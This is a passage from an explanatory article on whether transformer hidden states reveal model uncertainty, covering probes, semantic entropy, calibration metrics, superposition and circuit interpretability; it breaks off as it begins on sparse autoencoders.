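# Reading Uncertainty from the Internal States of Transformers

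## What hidden states are and what model uncertainty means

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from everything before it. Almost all current ones are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. After taking in a question and before producing the first word of an answer, a transformer computes vectors called hidden states, one for each piece of text at each layer of the network. It produces the answer from these vectors, but the numbers in them aren't labeled as representing, say, France or doubt.

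Hidden states interest researchers because language models produce false statements, called hallucinations, as fluently as true ones, and the wording often gives little sign of which are false. If the hidden states behind false answers differed consistently from those behind true ones, a developer could have the system decline to answer, look up the answer, or pass the question to a person. Whether they do differ, and what the difference would mean, depends on what a hidden state is and which of several meanings of "unsure" is being applied to the model.

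### From a question to a probability

Suppose the 8-billion-parameter model in Meta's Llama 3 family is given the question "What is the capital of France?" *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that this model has 32 layers, uses vectors of 4,096 numbers, and has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, the words and word fragments it takes as input and produces as output. A tokeniser splits the question into about seven tokens, one for each word and one for the question mark. The model then looks up each token's vector in a table called the embedding matrix. At this stage, the vector for "capital" is the same as it would be in a sentence about investment.

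Each layer then changes the vectors in two steps, described in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024). The first step, attention, moves information between tokens. For the question mark, for example, it gives each token so far a weight based on how well a "query" computed from the question mark matches a "key" computed from that token. The weights are positive and sum to one. The step applies a linear transformation to the tokens' vectors and takes their weighted sum. Each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token's vector can draw on the whole question. The second step, a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each token separately. It expands the vector to 14,336 numbers, applies a non-linear function, and reduces the result to 4,096 numbers.

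Neither step overwrites what was there. Both add to it:

x_mid = x_old + Attention(x_old, earlier tokens)

x_new = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

The model also rescales the vector before each step, which the formulas omit. The running sum is called the residual stream, and its value after a given layer is the token's hidden state at that layer.

After layer 32, the model normalises the last token's vector once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which turns 4,096 numbers into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If the only candidates were "Paris", "The" and "Lyon", with logits of 5, 3 and 1, their probabilities would be 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

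The vectors are hard to read because they contain so many numbers. With 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector, the model produces 131,072 numbers per token, or about 917,000 for the seven tokens of the question. The largest Llama 3 model, with 126 layers and vectors of 16,384 numbers, produces over two million per token.

The last layer's hidden state contains only a little more information than the full list of logits. It determines every logit, and because the unembedding matrix maps a smaller space into a much larger one, someone with all the logits could recover most of the hidden state, apart from its overall scale. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that in GPT-2 Small, which maps 768 dimensions to 50,257 logits, roughly a dozen directions have almost no direct effect on the logits, so information along them is hard to recover.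 A hidden-state reader has more to gain from earlier layers and earlier tokens, and from the information lost when someone reduces 128,000 probabilities to a single number, such as the probability of the top token.

### Four things that "unsure" can mean

Output confidence is measured from the model's output probabilities, such as the 0.867 on "Paris". Stated confidence is what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is. The model produces "90% sure" through the same next-token process as any other phrase, so the phrase is another answer rather than a direct measurement of confidence. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more data or computation could in principle remove it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the task itself and would remain however much the model had learned. Correctness depends on how the answer relates to the world, so a hidden state can carry information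 about it only through something that correlates with it.

Three questions pull these apart. The figures are invented, but none of them is far-fetched.

| Question | Output confidence in the top answer | Stated confidence | Source of uncertainty | Right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will this fair coin land heads or tails? | 50% | 50% | Chance | Half the time |
| In which village was a certain minor engraver born? | 50%, the rest on another village | 90% | Missing knowledge | Only by luck |
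| What share of the brain do people use? (The model answers "10%".) | 95% | 95% | Almost none | No |

The model has the same output confidence on the coin and engraver questions, but for different reasons. The brain question involves a common misconception and produces a confident error, meaning that the model answers wrongly while every reading of its confidence is high.

Statisticians have a formula for the first of these distinctions. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give it in its standard form, which imagines not one model but many, all compatible with the training data:

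total entropy = average entropy of the individual models + disagreement between the models

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. An even split between two answers has an entropy of one bit, and certainty has zero. When several models answer the same question, the entropy of their pooled prediction is the total uncertainty. The average of their individual entropies is the aleatoric part. The remainder is the epistemic part, which measures how much the models disagree and equals the mutual information between the answer and the model's parameters. Suppose there are two models. On the coin, both give 50/50, so the total and the average are each one bit and the disagreement is zero. On the engraver, one model is certain of the first village and the other of the second. Their pooled prediction is again 50/50, with an entropy of one bit, but each model has zero entropy, so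 the whole bit is disagreement. On the brain question, both models are certain of the same wrong answer, "10%", so there is no uncertainty to measure and every term is zero.

A deployed language model has only one set of parameters, so there is no disagreement between models to measure. Lin and colleagues point out that this makes the epistemic term zero by construction, and all remaining spread counts as noise in the task, even where it comes from missing knowledge. The split also depends on the class of models considered. The distinction matters because the two kinds of uncertainty call for different responses. An ambiguous request calls for a clarifying question, and a missing fact calls for a search. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work in which small probes on hidden states distinguished inherently unanswerable questions from ones that a larger model could answer. If that result holds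 up, hidden states can be used to separate the two kinds of uncertainty, which a single entropy figure cannot do.

### What a probe computes

A probe is a small classifier that takes a hidden state as its input. The usual kind is linear:

score = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. To compute w·h, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), converts any number z to a number between 0 and 1.

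A probe for a hidden state of only three numbers might have weights w = (0.8, 0.5, −0.4) and bias b = −0.3. For an answer with h = (2.0, −1.0, 0.5), multiplying each weight by the matching number in h gives 1.6, −0.5 and −0.2, which sum to 0.9. Adding b gives 0.6, and the sigmoid of 0.6 is about 0.65. For another answer with h = (−1.0, 0.4, 1.0), the same steps give −1.3 and a score of about 0.21. If the label in training was "this answer is correct", these scores mean that the first answer is more likely to be correct, according to the probe.

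For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a probe on one layer has only 4,097 adjustable numbers. It measures how far the hidden state extends in the direction of w and ignores movement at right angles to it. The probe therefore takes little compute and is easy to inspect, but a linear probe can miss information that the model stores in a more complex way, for instance in superposition, where many features share overlapping directions.

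The meaning of a probe's score depends on the label the probe was trained to predict. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains probes to predict whether a model's answers to a question vary in meaning across repeated samples, not whether they are correct. Such a probe could work perfectly and still rate the brain question as safe if the model gives the same wrong answer each time.

### Estimates that need no hidden states

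A probe has to compete with estimates that anyone can make without opening the model up, and some of these are free.

Measuring output confidence requires no model runs beyond the one that generates the answer, as long as the provider releases the token probabilities. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) notes that closed models frequently return these probabilities along with the most likely alternatives, which is enough to estimate the entropy −Σ p log p. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, assume a commercial service that returns only text.

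Even with full access, token probabilities have known faults. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so long answers look unlikely just because they are long. Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens helps, though Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar say in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) that this has little theoretical backing. Token probabilities also mix uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about phrasing. In the example above, "The" had a probability of 0.117, but it may be the start of "The capital of France is Paris". Token probabilities may also be less reliable for recent reasoning models, according to earlier research cited in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026).

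Kuhn and colleagues designed semantic entropy to deal with the phrasing problem. The method samples several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same thing, adds up the probability in each group and computes the entropy over the groups. Two answers match if a smaller language model finds that each implies the other, given the question. In their example, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The ordinary entropy, using natural logarithms, is 0.94, and merging the two Paris answers lowers it to 0.33. The automatic matching agreed with human labels on 92.7% of the pairs they checked from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

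*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) reports the larger test, with ten samples per question across 30 combinations of model and task. On AUROC, a ranking score where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, semantic entropy scored 0.790 and ordinary entropy 0.691. A probe on the model's final hidden state scored 0.687, so using the model's internal states did not guarantee a better result. Semantic entropy also makes mistakes. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, one model sometimes gave the year and sometimes the full date, and the clustering counted these as different answers.

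Semantic entropy detects what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model gave the right variant of a protein on some runs and a wrong one on others. They exclude errors that a model repeats consistently because its training data contained them, so the method covers the engraver question but not the brain question. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) shows that, for a single fixed model, semantic entropy is exactly the aleatoric term of the decomposition. Yet in practice people use it to detect ignorance. This works only because a model that lacks knowledge often gives different answers across runs, and the method cannot distinguish the engraver question from the coin.

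This method requires sampling several answers, and generating ten takes roughly ten times as much compute as generating one. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) reports an estimator that reaches the same performance with 41% fewer samples on average, but it still needs several. The main practical argument for probes is that they need only one pass through the model, and no generated answer if they read the state at the end of the question.

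Stated confidence takes only a few extra tokens and works with any model that can follow an instruction. Wang and Zhang caution that the number may reflect a learned style of communication more than the model's knowledge. However, *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* cites evidence that stated confidence can be better calibrated than token probabilities in models tuned on human preferences. P(True), as defined in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), falls between the two methods. It asks the model whether a proposed answer is correct and takes the probability of the reply "True".

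Wang and Zhang compared 24 of these text-only methods on four models. Averaged over three sets of open-ended questions, a confidence stated once, after written reasoning, had an AUROC of 0.72, and semantic entropy from five samples had 0.76. Asking for a stated confidence five times and averaging the results within each group of matching answers gave 0.81. A single stated confidence is therefore a weak baseline for judging a probe.

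### Scoring a detector

Two reasonable measures can give opposite results in comparisons like these. Here are ten answers, five of them right, with confidence scores from two made-up detectors.

| Answer | Right? | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| 4 | No | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| 5 | Yes | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 6 | Yes | 0.94 | 0.40 |
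| 7 | No | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| 8 | No | 0.92 | 0.15 |
| 9 | No | 0.91 | 0.12 |
| 10 | No | 0.90 | 0.08 |

AUROC is the share of right–wrong pairs in which the right answer has the higher score. Five right and five wrong answers make 25 pairs. Two of these are in the wrong order (answer 4 paired with answers 5 and 6), so the AUROC is 23/25, or 0.92. Both detectors rank the answers identically, so they have the same AUROC.

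Accuracy at a given coverage also depends only on how the scores rank the questions. If the system answers the five questions with the highest scores and declines the other five, it gets four right, which is 80% accuracy at 50% coverage. Accuracy is 100% at 30% coverage and 50% when the system answers all ten.

Calibration is how closely confidence scores match the fraction of answers that are correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) is computed by sorting answers into bins by confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. Detector A's scores all lie between 0.90 and 0.99, with a mean of 0.945, but half the answers are wrong, so its ECE is 0.445, which is very poor. Detector B's ECE is zero with two bins split at 0.5, because the top five scores average 0.80 and four of those five answers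 are right, while the bottom five average 0.20 and one is right. With ten bins, its ECE rises to 0.26 on the same data. Lin and colleagues warn that the choice of bins can change which method scores best, which seems plausible with small samples.

The Brier score does not use bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. Detector A scores 0.43 and detector B scores 0.12. A third detector that gave every answer 0.5 would score 0.25, better than A, and would have an ECE of zero, but it would be useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

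Both failures appear in real measurements. Wang and Zhang had the small model Qwen3-4B state its confidence after reasoning on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. It answered only 26% of the questions correctly, and its stated confidence was informative, with an AUROC of 0.73, but poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.64. GPT-5-mini showed the reverse on CoQA, an easier conversational set, with 96% accuracy, an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of only 0.68. A model that is nearly always right can get a low ECE by stating near-certainty on every question.

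Poor calibration is a less serious defect in a probe than poor ranking. A rescaling fitted on some labelled answers can correct calibration, but it preserves the order of the scores, so it cannot fix a bad ranking. AUROC, which measures ranking, can also be misleading. If longer answers are more often wrong, any score that tracks length will rank answers well, and Lin and colleagues identify this as a confound in common evaluations of language models.

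### What would count as revealing uncertainty

A good AUROC shows that some pattern in the hidden states correlates with the label, which is a much weaker claim than that the hidden states reveal uncertainty. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026), a probe on the first 48 tokens of a model's reasoning, before it had stated any answer, predicted whether the answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.515 for token confidence. On a second set of questions, however, token confidence combined with simple facts about the question did about as well as the probe, which suggests that much of the signal could be the difficulty of the question. The probe still scored a correct answer above an incorrect answer to the same question 74% of the time, so difficulty does not explain all of the signal. The experiments did not show that the model itself used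 the information the probe read.

Each kind of evidence has to show something different. A theoretical argument would need to explain why training should leave uncertainty in the hidden states, in a form that a simple probe can read. Decomposing the states would have to reveal a component that responds to missing knowledge in general, not just to something like unusual surnames. In a correlational study, the probe has to outperform output confidence on the same answers, and controls have to rule out that it is detecting difficulty, length or topic instead. If the probe has found uncertainty rather than a quirk of one dataset, the same w and b should work on subjects outside its training data. If the model uses the signal, changing the hidden state along that direction should change the model's confidence predictably. A comparison with the model's own statements would need to find something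 in the hidden states that the statements leave out or get wrong. In practical use, the probe has to improve decisions enough to justify running it instead of drawing a few extra samples.

The coin, the engraver and the brain question are a demanding test of any such claim. If a detector gives the coin and the engraver the same score, it has measured the spread of the answers, which entropy already does. A detector that flags the brain question has picked up something other than uncertainty, since the model is not uncertain there by any measure of confidence, and a separate argument would be needed to identify what it has picked up.

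## Why hidden states are hard to read in theory

There is little reason to expect each of the 4,096 numbers in a Llama hidden state to stand for one property of the text, so a researcher can't count on finding a single number that tracks doubt. Models can store more properties than they have dimensions, and the effect of one part of a transformer depends on what the other parts are doing. Even someone who recorded the whole computation could explain it in several incompatible ways. These obstacles are a serious problem for attempts to explain everything a model does, but less so for a probe, which has to read only one property.

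### More features than dimensions

A feature is a property that a model represents, such as "this text is in French". This definition is loose, and in *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three alternatives: any function of the input, a property that people can understand, or a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They lean towards the third. On their account, each feature has a direction in hidden-state space, and the hidden state is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by how strongly the feature is present.

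Features represented by perpendicular directions don't interfere with one another, but a space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 such directions. A language model could use far more features than that, since it has some knowledge of people whose names appear less than once in a million tokens. Superposition allows a model to represent more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

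The smallest case has two features and one dimension. Let the hidden state be the single number h = x₁ − x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the strengths of the features. To recover them, the network computes ReLU(h) for the first and ReLU(−h) for the second, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If only the first feature is on, with strength 1, then h = 1 and the network correctly recovers 1 and 0. If only the second is on, with strength 1, then h = −1 and the network correctly recovers 0 and 1. If both are on with strength 1, then h = 0 and the network wrongly recovers 0 for both.

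How much this overlap matters depends on how often the features are on together. If each of two features is on half the time, independently of the other, both are on in a third of the cases where at least one is on. If each is on 1% of the time, both are on in only about one such case in 200. Features that are rarely on are called sparse, and overlap between sparse features rarely causes problems.

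Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to do this on artificial data. Each network received a list of feature strengths, compressed it to fewer numbers, and reconstructed the list, with larger penalties for errors on more important features. Given five features and two dimensions, a network kept only the two most important features when all five were always on. When each feature was off 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposites like the pair above. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. A network without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions, because it could not filter out the interference.

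In a large space the overlaps are much smaller. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have an overlap (the dot product of two vectors of length 1) that averages zero and has a typical size of 1/√4096, or 1/64. If 100 other features are active, each with a strength of 1, their overlaps with the feature of interest partly cancel, so the total noise grows with the square root of their number, to √100/64, or about 0.16. The dot product of the hidden state with the feature's direction is then roughly 1 ± 0.16 when the feature is on and 0 ± 0.16 when it is off. A cut-off at 0.5 gives the wrong answer about once in 1,500 readings. With 1,000 other features active, the noise is 0.49 and about one reading in six is wrong.

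The noise depends on how many features are active at once, not on how many the model stores. A model with a million features could therefore keep the noise at 0.16 if only about 100 were active at any time. Reading a single feature would be easy, but listing all the active ones would be hard because, at one error in 1,500, the cut-off would wrongly report almost 700 inactive features as active, several times the number that really were.

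Trained networks arrange their features systematically. In the toy models, features that tended to occur together ended up at right angles where there was room, which reduces interference between them. Elhage and colleagues expect superposition to carry over to real models but are much less sure that the geometry will.

Interference that stays the same across a dataset is a bigger problem for a probe than random noise. If 20 features are on in every medical question, they shift the reading of any other feature by a fixed amount, typically √20/64, or 0.07. Legal questions have a different set of features and so a different shift. A shift of this size hardly matters for a feature with a strength of 1, but it could move a weak signal of doubt across the cut-off. Elhage and colleagues give a similar warning about the simple method of comparing a hidden state with those of known examples of some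 behaviour, because unrelated features can overlap enough to make two states look alike.

### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Individual numbers in the hidden state have no special status in the residual stream, so looking at them one by one is unlikely to avoid the problem. If an engineer rotated the whole space and applied the reverse rotation wherever a layer reads from it, the model would behave as before, but every number in the hidden state would be different. This argument is a simplification, since studies cited in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) found unusually large values concentrated in particular positions. Still, it gives a reason to look for directions instead of positions.

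The non-linear function in an MLP acts on each neuron separately, which gives training some reason to line features up with neurons. Superposition has the opposite effect. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with five neurons on ten features. When the features were on most of the time, each neuron that the network used represented one feature. When each feature was on no more than 4% of the time, the network represented each one with a pair of neurons. Five neurons form exactly ten pairs, and each neuron belongs to four of them, so each neuron responds to four features that may have nothing in common. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

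A researcher who found that a neuron fires when a model lacks a fact would therefore need to check what else makes it fire. Looking only at the strongest responses can mislead. In the toy models, many neurons had one feature with a large weight and several others with small weights, so the examples that activated a neuron most strongly all looked alike, while those that activated it weakly were a mixture.

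Both problems also occur outside transformers. The toy networks have no attention, and researchers have found polysemantic neurons in image classifiers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) traces the idea that a network can spread one concept over many units to 1986 work by Geoffrey Hinton and others.

### Whether networks also compute in superposition

Elhage and colleagues tested whether a network can also compute with features that it stores in overlapping directions, a stronger claim than storage alone. They trained a network with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. The obvious method takes two neurons per feature, one for positive inputs and one for negative, so 40 neurons can handle 20 features. When the features were sparse enough, the network approximated the absolute value for more than 40 of them, using every neuron for several features.

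A second demonstration has come under doubt. In 2025, Braun and colleagues presented a toy network that seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. On sparse inputs, it beat the benchmark, a network that computes 50 of the functions perfectly and ignores the rest (average error 0.083). Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the design, which added a small mixture of the other inputs to the intended ReLU value in each target. When they removed the mixture, the network no longer beat the benchmark. A network trained with the mixture fell back to the benchmark's level as soon as they trained it further on clean targets, so the mixture hadn't merely helped it find a good solution. Within limits, a stronger mixture gave a larger advantage.

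That is good evidence that the network got its low error by fitting the mixture, not by squeezing in extra functions. The explanation is incomplete, though, because a solution that Bhagat and colleagues derived from the mixture alone beat the benchmark but did not do as well as the trained network. The criticism does not apply directly to the absolute value experiment, which used a different design. Still, it leaves less evidence for computation in superposition than for storage in superposition, and storage is enough to blur a reading of a hidden state.

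Superposition also makes it hard to trace where a signal of doubt comes from, even if every feature is known. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, point out that when two layers both hold overlapping features, the connections between the features overlap too. Calculating how strongly each feature in one layer affects each feature in the next will therefore turn up many connections that exist only because directions happen to overlap. In one experiment, they trained two copies of a network with 100 features in 20 dimensions, starting from different random values. The useful connections were positive in both copies, while the accidental ones in one copy were unrelated to those in the other.

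Useful and accidental connections can be the same size, so discarding small connections doesn't solve the problem. Testing connections one at a time is slow because there are so many. Olah and colleagues already work with tens of millions of features in a model, which makes at least a hundred trillion pairs. They call their note preliminary and ask readers to give it little confidence, but the number of pairs doesn't depend on their experiments.

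### Features that are not single directions

So far, we have assumed that each feature has one direction. Elhage and colleagues give reasons to expect this. Most of a network's arithmetic is linear, and a neuron in the next layer can detect a feature stored along a direction in one step, while a feature stored in a more complicated way takes several. However, Sutter and colleagues cite a series of studies as strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly.

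A linear probe can fail even when the hidden state fully determines whether the model's answer is right. Suppose two numbers in a hidden state are each +1 or −1, all four combinations are equally common, and the answer is right exactly when the two signs match. The right answers are then at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the wrong ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Whatever weights a linear probe uses, the two right answers get scores equally far above and below the probe's bias, and so do the two wrong ones, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5. A probe that first multiplied the two numbers would classify every case correctly.

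A linear probe's failure therefore doesn't show that the information is missing. A more flexible probe might find it, but flexibility also has a drawback, which is clearest in the work on competing explanations below.

### Parts whose effects depend on the rest

The residual stream is a sum of the layers' contributions, but these cannot be separated cleanly because normalisation rescales the total before each step. Suppose an attention step has added 3 units in one direction and an MLP has added 4 units at right angles to it. The total has length 5, so after rescaling to length 1, the two contributions are 0.6 and 0.8. Without the MLP's contribution, the attention step's would be 1.0, and its effect on the next layer would be two-thirds larger even though its output had not changed.

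A component can lower the model's confidence by lengthening the final hidden state in a direction that has almost no direct effect on the logits. Rescaling then shrinks every logit difference and makes the output probabilities more even. Some neurons, known as entropy neurons, appear to work this way.

Attention adds a second dependence, because its weights must sum to one. If the question mark gives "France" a score of 2 and one other token a score of 0, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. If the question also mentions Germany, with a score of 2, the weight on "France" falls to 0.47, even though its score is still 2. The scores also depend on the hidden states of the tokens involved, which earlier layers have already altered.

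This kind of attention is the defining part of a transformer. Many other deep networks also normalise their internal values, so the difficulty caused by normalisation is more widespread, though transformers normalise before every step.

Neural networks in general contain redundancy. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which engineers pruned networks and found that only a fraction of the neurons and connections were critical to performance. Two parts may carry the same information, so that either is enough, or a later part may compensate for the loss of an earlier one by changing its output. The residual stream makes this compensation possible because each layer reads the sum of everything before it, so removing an earlier contribution changes the layer's input. A researcher who removes a component and sees no change in the model's confidence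 therefore can't rule out that the component contributed to it.

### Several explanations for one behaviour

Suppose a tiny network has to report whether two yes/no inputs, a and b, differ. It has four neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(a − b)

h₂ = ReLU(b − a)

h₃ = ReLU(a + b)

h₄ = ReLU(a + b − 1)

Its output is ½(h₁ + h₂) + ½(h₃ − 2h₄), and anything above 0.25 counts as "they differ".

| a, b | First pair adds ½(h₁ + h₂) | Second pair adds ½(h₃ − 2h₄) | Output |
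|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each pair of neurons gives the right answer without the other, using a different method. The first pair checks whether a is on without b, or b without a. The second checks whether at least one input is on, then subtracts the case where both are. If we define an explanation as a part of the network that reproduces all the network's answers when everything else is set to zero, this network has two explanations that share no neurons.

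The example contains two complete solutions by design, but Méloux and colleagues found the same thing in networks that were not built that way. They trained small networks on logical functions, including the one above, for which the network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. At that size they could check every candidate explanation. Some researchers first look for a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour, and then ask what it computes. With this approach, Méloux and colleagues found many circuits that made no errors, and more than one valid interpretation of a given circuit. Other researchers start from an algorithm and look for it in the network. When Méloux and colleagues tried this with only two candidate algorithms, they found perfect matches for both, each in several places.

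It is fair to reply that the true explanation of the tiny network is that it does both things and adds them up, but testing whether a part reproduces the answers can't show that this explanation is better than the other two. Requiring an explanation to include everything that affects the output would exclude the smaller circuits, but in a large model it might leave an explanation nearly as complicated as the model. Méloux and colleagues also consider a more relaxed view, on which an explanation only has to predict what the model does or let people control it, so having several explanations is not a defect.

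Sutter and colleagues show that hidden states are even harder to interpret when the method for comparing a network with an algorithm is too flexible. To test whether a network follows a given algorithm, researchers run it on two inputs. They take the part of the hidden state thought to hold one of the algorithm's intermediate values, copy it from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. An alignment map specifies which part to copy. Most researchers allow only linear maps, such as rotations. Sutter and colleagues proved that allowing any reversible function makes it possible to match any network to any algorithm.

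The proof relies on assumptions that the paper describes as reasonable. Informally, different inputs must produce different hidden states, and the hidden states at the layer in question must be able to produce every output. Much of the problem comes from the first assumption, because it lets a flexible enough map identify the input from its hidden state and relabel it with whatever value the algorithm calls for. The second ensures that some hidden state gives the output the algorithm predicts after the swap. In the tiny network, h₁ and h₂ are both zero when the inputs are 0, 0 and when they are 1, 1. Those two neurons alone fail the first assumption, so no map could read "both inputs are on" from them.

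Experiments agreed with the theorem. In one task, language models from the Pythia family had to work out who receives something in a sentence such as "After Ana and Tom met, Tom handed the keys to", where the right continuation is "Ana". Sutter and colleagues' maps predicted the effect of the swaps with 100% accuracy even in copies with random weights, which had learned nothing. The researchers also found a match in the smallest trained models, which can't do the task.

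As training progressed, however, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match. This suggests that a simple map's success is evidence about the network, even though an unrestricted map's success is not. It is hard to decide how simple a map must be for its success to count. Allowing only linear maps rules out trivial matches but assumes that features are linear.

A probe maps hidden states to labels, and even a linear probe can be too flexible. Given 4,097 hidden states of 4,096 numbers each, some linear probe will perfectly separate any assignment of "right" and "wrong" labels, even a random one, as long as the hidden states don't all lie on one hyperplane. A perfect score on a few thousand training questions is therefore no evidence that the hidden states encode whether an answer is right. That evidence has to come from the probe's score on questions it wasn't trained on.

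### How hard it is to find a circuit

Méloux and colleagues could search exhaustively because six neurons have only 64 subsets. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 458,752 MLP neurons, and the number of their subsets has about 138,000 digits. The number of possible circuits is even larger because a circuit also specifies connections. Méloux and colleagues describe listing all circuits in a complex model as computationally intractable, citing *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), by Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham.

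A hardness result of this kind usually concerns the worst case. No fast method is likely to solve every instance of the search problem, but the instances that come up in practice may still be manageable. For example, planning delivery routes is hard in the worst case, yet companies do it every day with methods that usually find a good route, though they can't always prove it is the best one. Reading the hidden states of trained language models might be similarly manageable, but we can't determine that from worst-case theory.

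Méloux and colleagues note that existing methods decide component by component what belongs in a circuit. The tiny network shows why this doesn't guarantee a working circuit. Removing h₁, h₂ or h₃ alone leaves every answer correct, but removing h₄ alone makes the network wrongly indicate a difference when both inputs are on. A method that kept only the neurons whose removal causes errors would therefore keep only h₄, which never indicates a difference by itself.

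Training a linear probe is far easier than finding circuits. The standard fitting procedure can't get stuck in a poor local minimum, and an ordinary computer can fit 4,097 numbers to a few thousand examples in seconds. The difficulty of finding circuits is therefore not a reason to reject probes, although a probe that is easy to fit may not be useful.

### Reading one property without the rest

A probe might measure uncertainty without a full account of how the model works. Superposition allows this, since interference that would prevent researchers from recovering a full list of features can still leave any single one readable. Non-uniqueness also matters less, because two probes with different weights may predict errors equally well, and someone who only wants the prediction can use either. The predictions are also easy to check against the model's actual mistakes, whereas nobody has a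 verified description of a large language model's circuits to check an explanation against.

A probe could predict errors well even if the model has no feature for doubt. It could combine directions for rare names, exact dates and obscure places, all of which accompany wrong answers in its training questions. Whether that counts as reading the model's uncertainty depends on which of three claims is being made, and people often conflate them.

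The weakest claim, that the hidden state contains information about whether the answer is right, is almost trivial. Suppose that different questions produce different hidden states and that the model always writes its most probable token. Each hidden state then corresponds to one question, which determines the answer and whether it is right. This holds even for the question about how much of the brain people use. It also holds for the hidden states of a network with random weights, and for the text of the question itself. A large enough lookup table could use any of these to detect every error on the questions it listed, but it would be useless for any other question.

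A stronger claim is that a probe can extract the information. Whether it can depends on the type of probe, the amount of training data and the set of questions. In the example with matching signs, the information is present, but a linear probe can extract none of it. Barez and colleagues describe a wave of probing studies between 2016 and 2019 that produced a large catalogue of what models' internal values contain, and they warn that researchers still need to be careful about what they conclude from such findings.

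The strongest claim is that the model uses the information. Naseem (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, repeats an established caution that a highly accurate probe doesn't show that later computation depends on what the probe reads. Imagine a hidden state with two numbers, p and q, where q records how rare a name is. If later layers read only p, a probe on q may predict errors very well, but changing q won't affect the answer or the model's confidence. The argument from Elhage and colleagues about what the next layer can pick out in one step gives some reason to expect that information a model uses will be easy to extract, but no reason to expect that the model uses whatever is easy to extract.

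One way to test a signal is to change it and see whether the model's confidence changes too, but normalisation complicates this test. In a real transformer, a large change to q would lengthen the hidden state, and rescaling would then shrink p. The model's confidence could change as a result, even if no later layer uses q. An experiment on a supposed uncertainty direction therefore needs to compare the effect of changes in that direction with the effect of changes of the same size in other directions.

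## Attempts to translate hidden states into readable parts

Training a probe requires labels, so someone has to decide in advance what to look for. Researchers have also tried to make hidden states readable without choosing first. Some methods split a hidden state into parts that people can recognise, and others have a second language model describe it in words. If one of these methods worked well enough, a developer could check whether the hidden state behind an answer about an obscure engraver contained any sign of doubt.

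### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. SAEs are meant to address superposition, in which the directions of different features overlap. If only a few features are active at a time, a network trained on enough hidden states might still learn their directions.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then Anthropic's medium-sized model. The first half of an SAE, the encoder, computes a strength for each feature:

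fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ)

Here x is the hidden state. Each feature has its own weights wᵢ and bias bᵢ, much like a linear probe, except that no labels tell it what to detect. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the hidden state from the strengths:

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Each dᵢ is the direction that belongs to feature i. Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise the average of:

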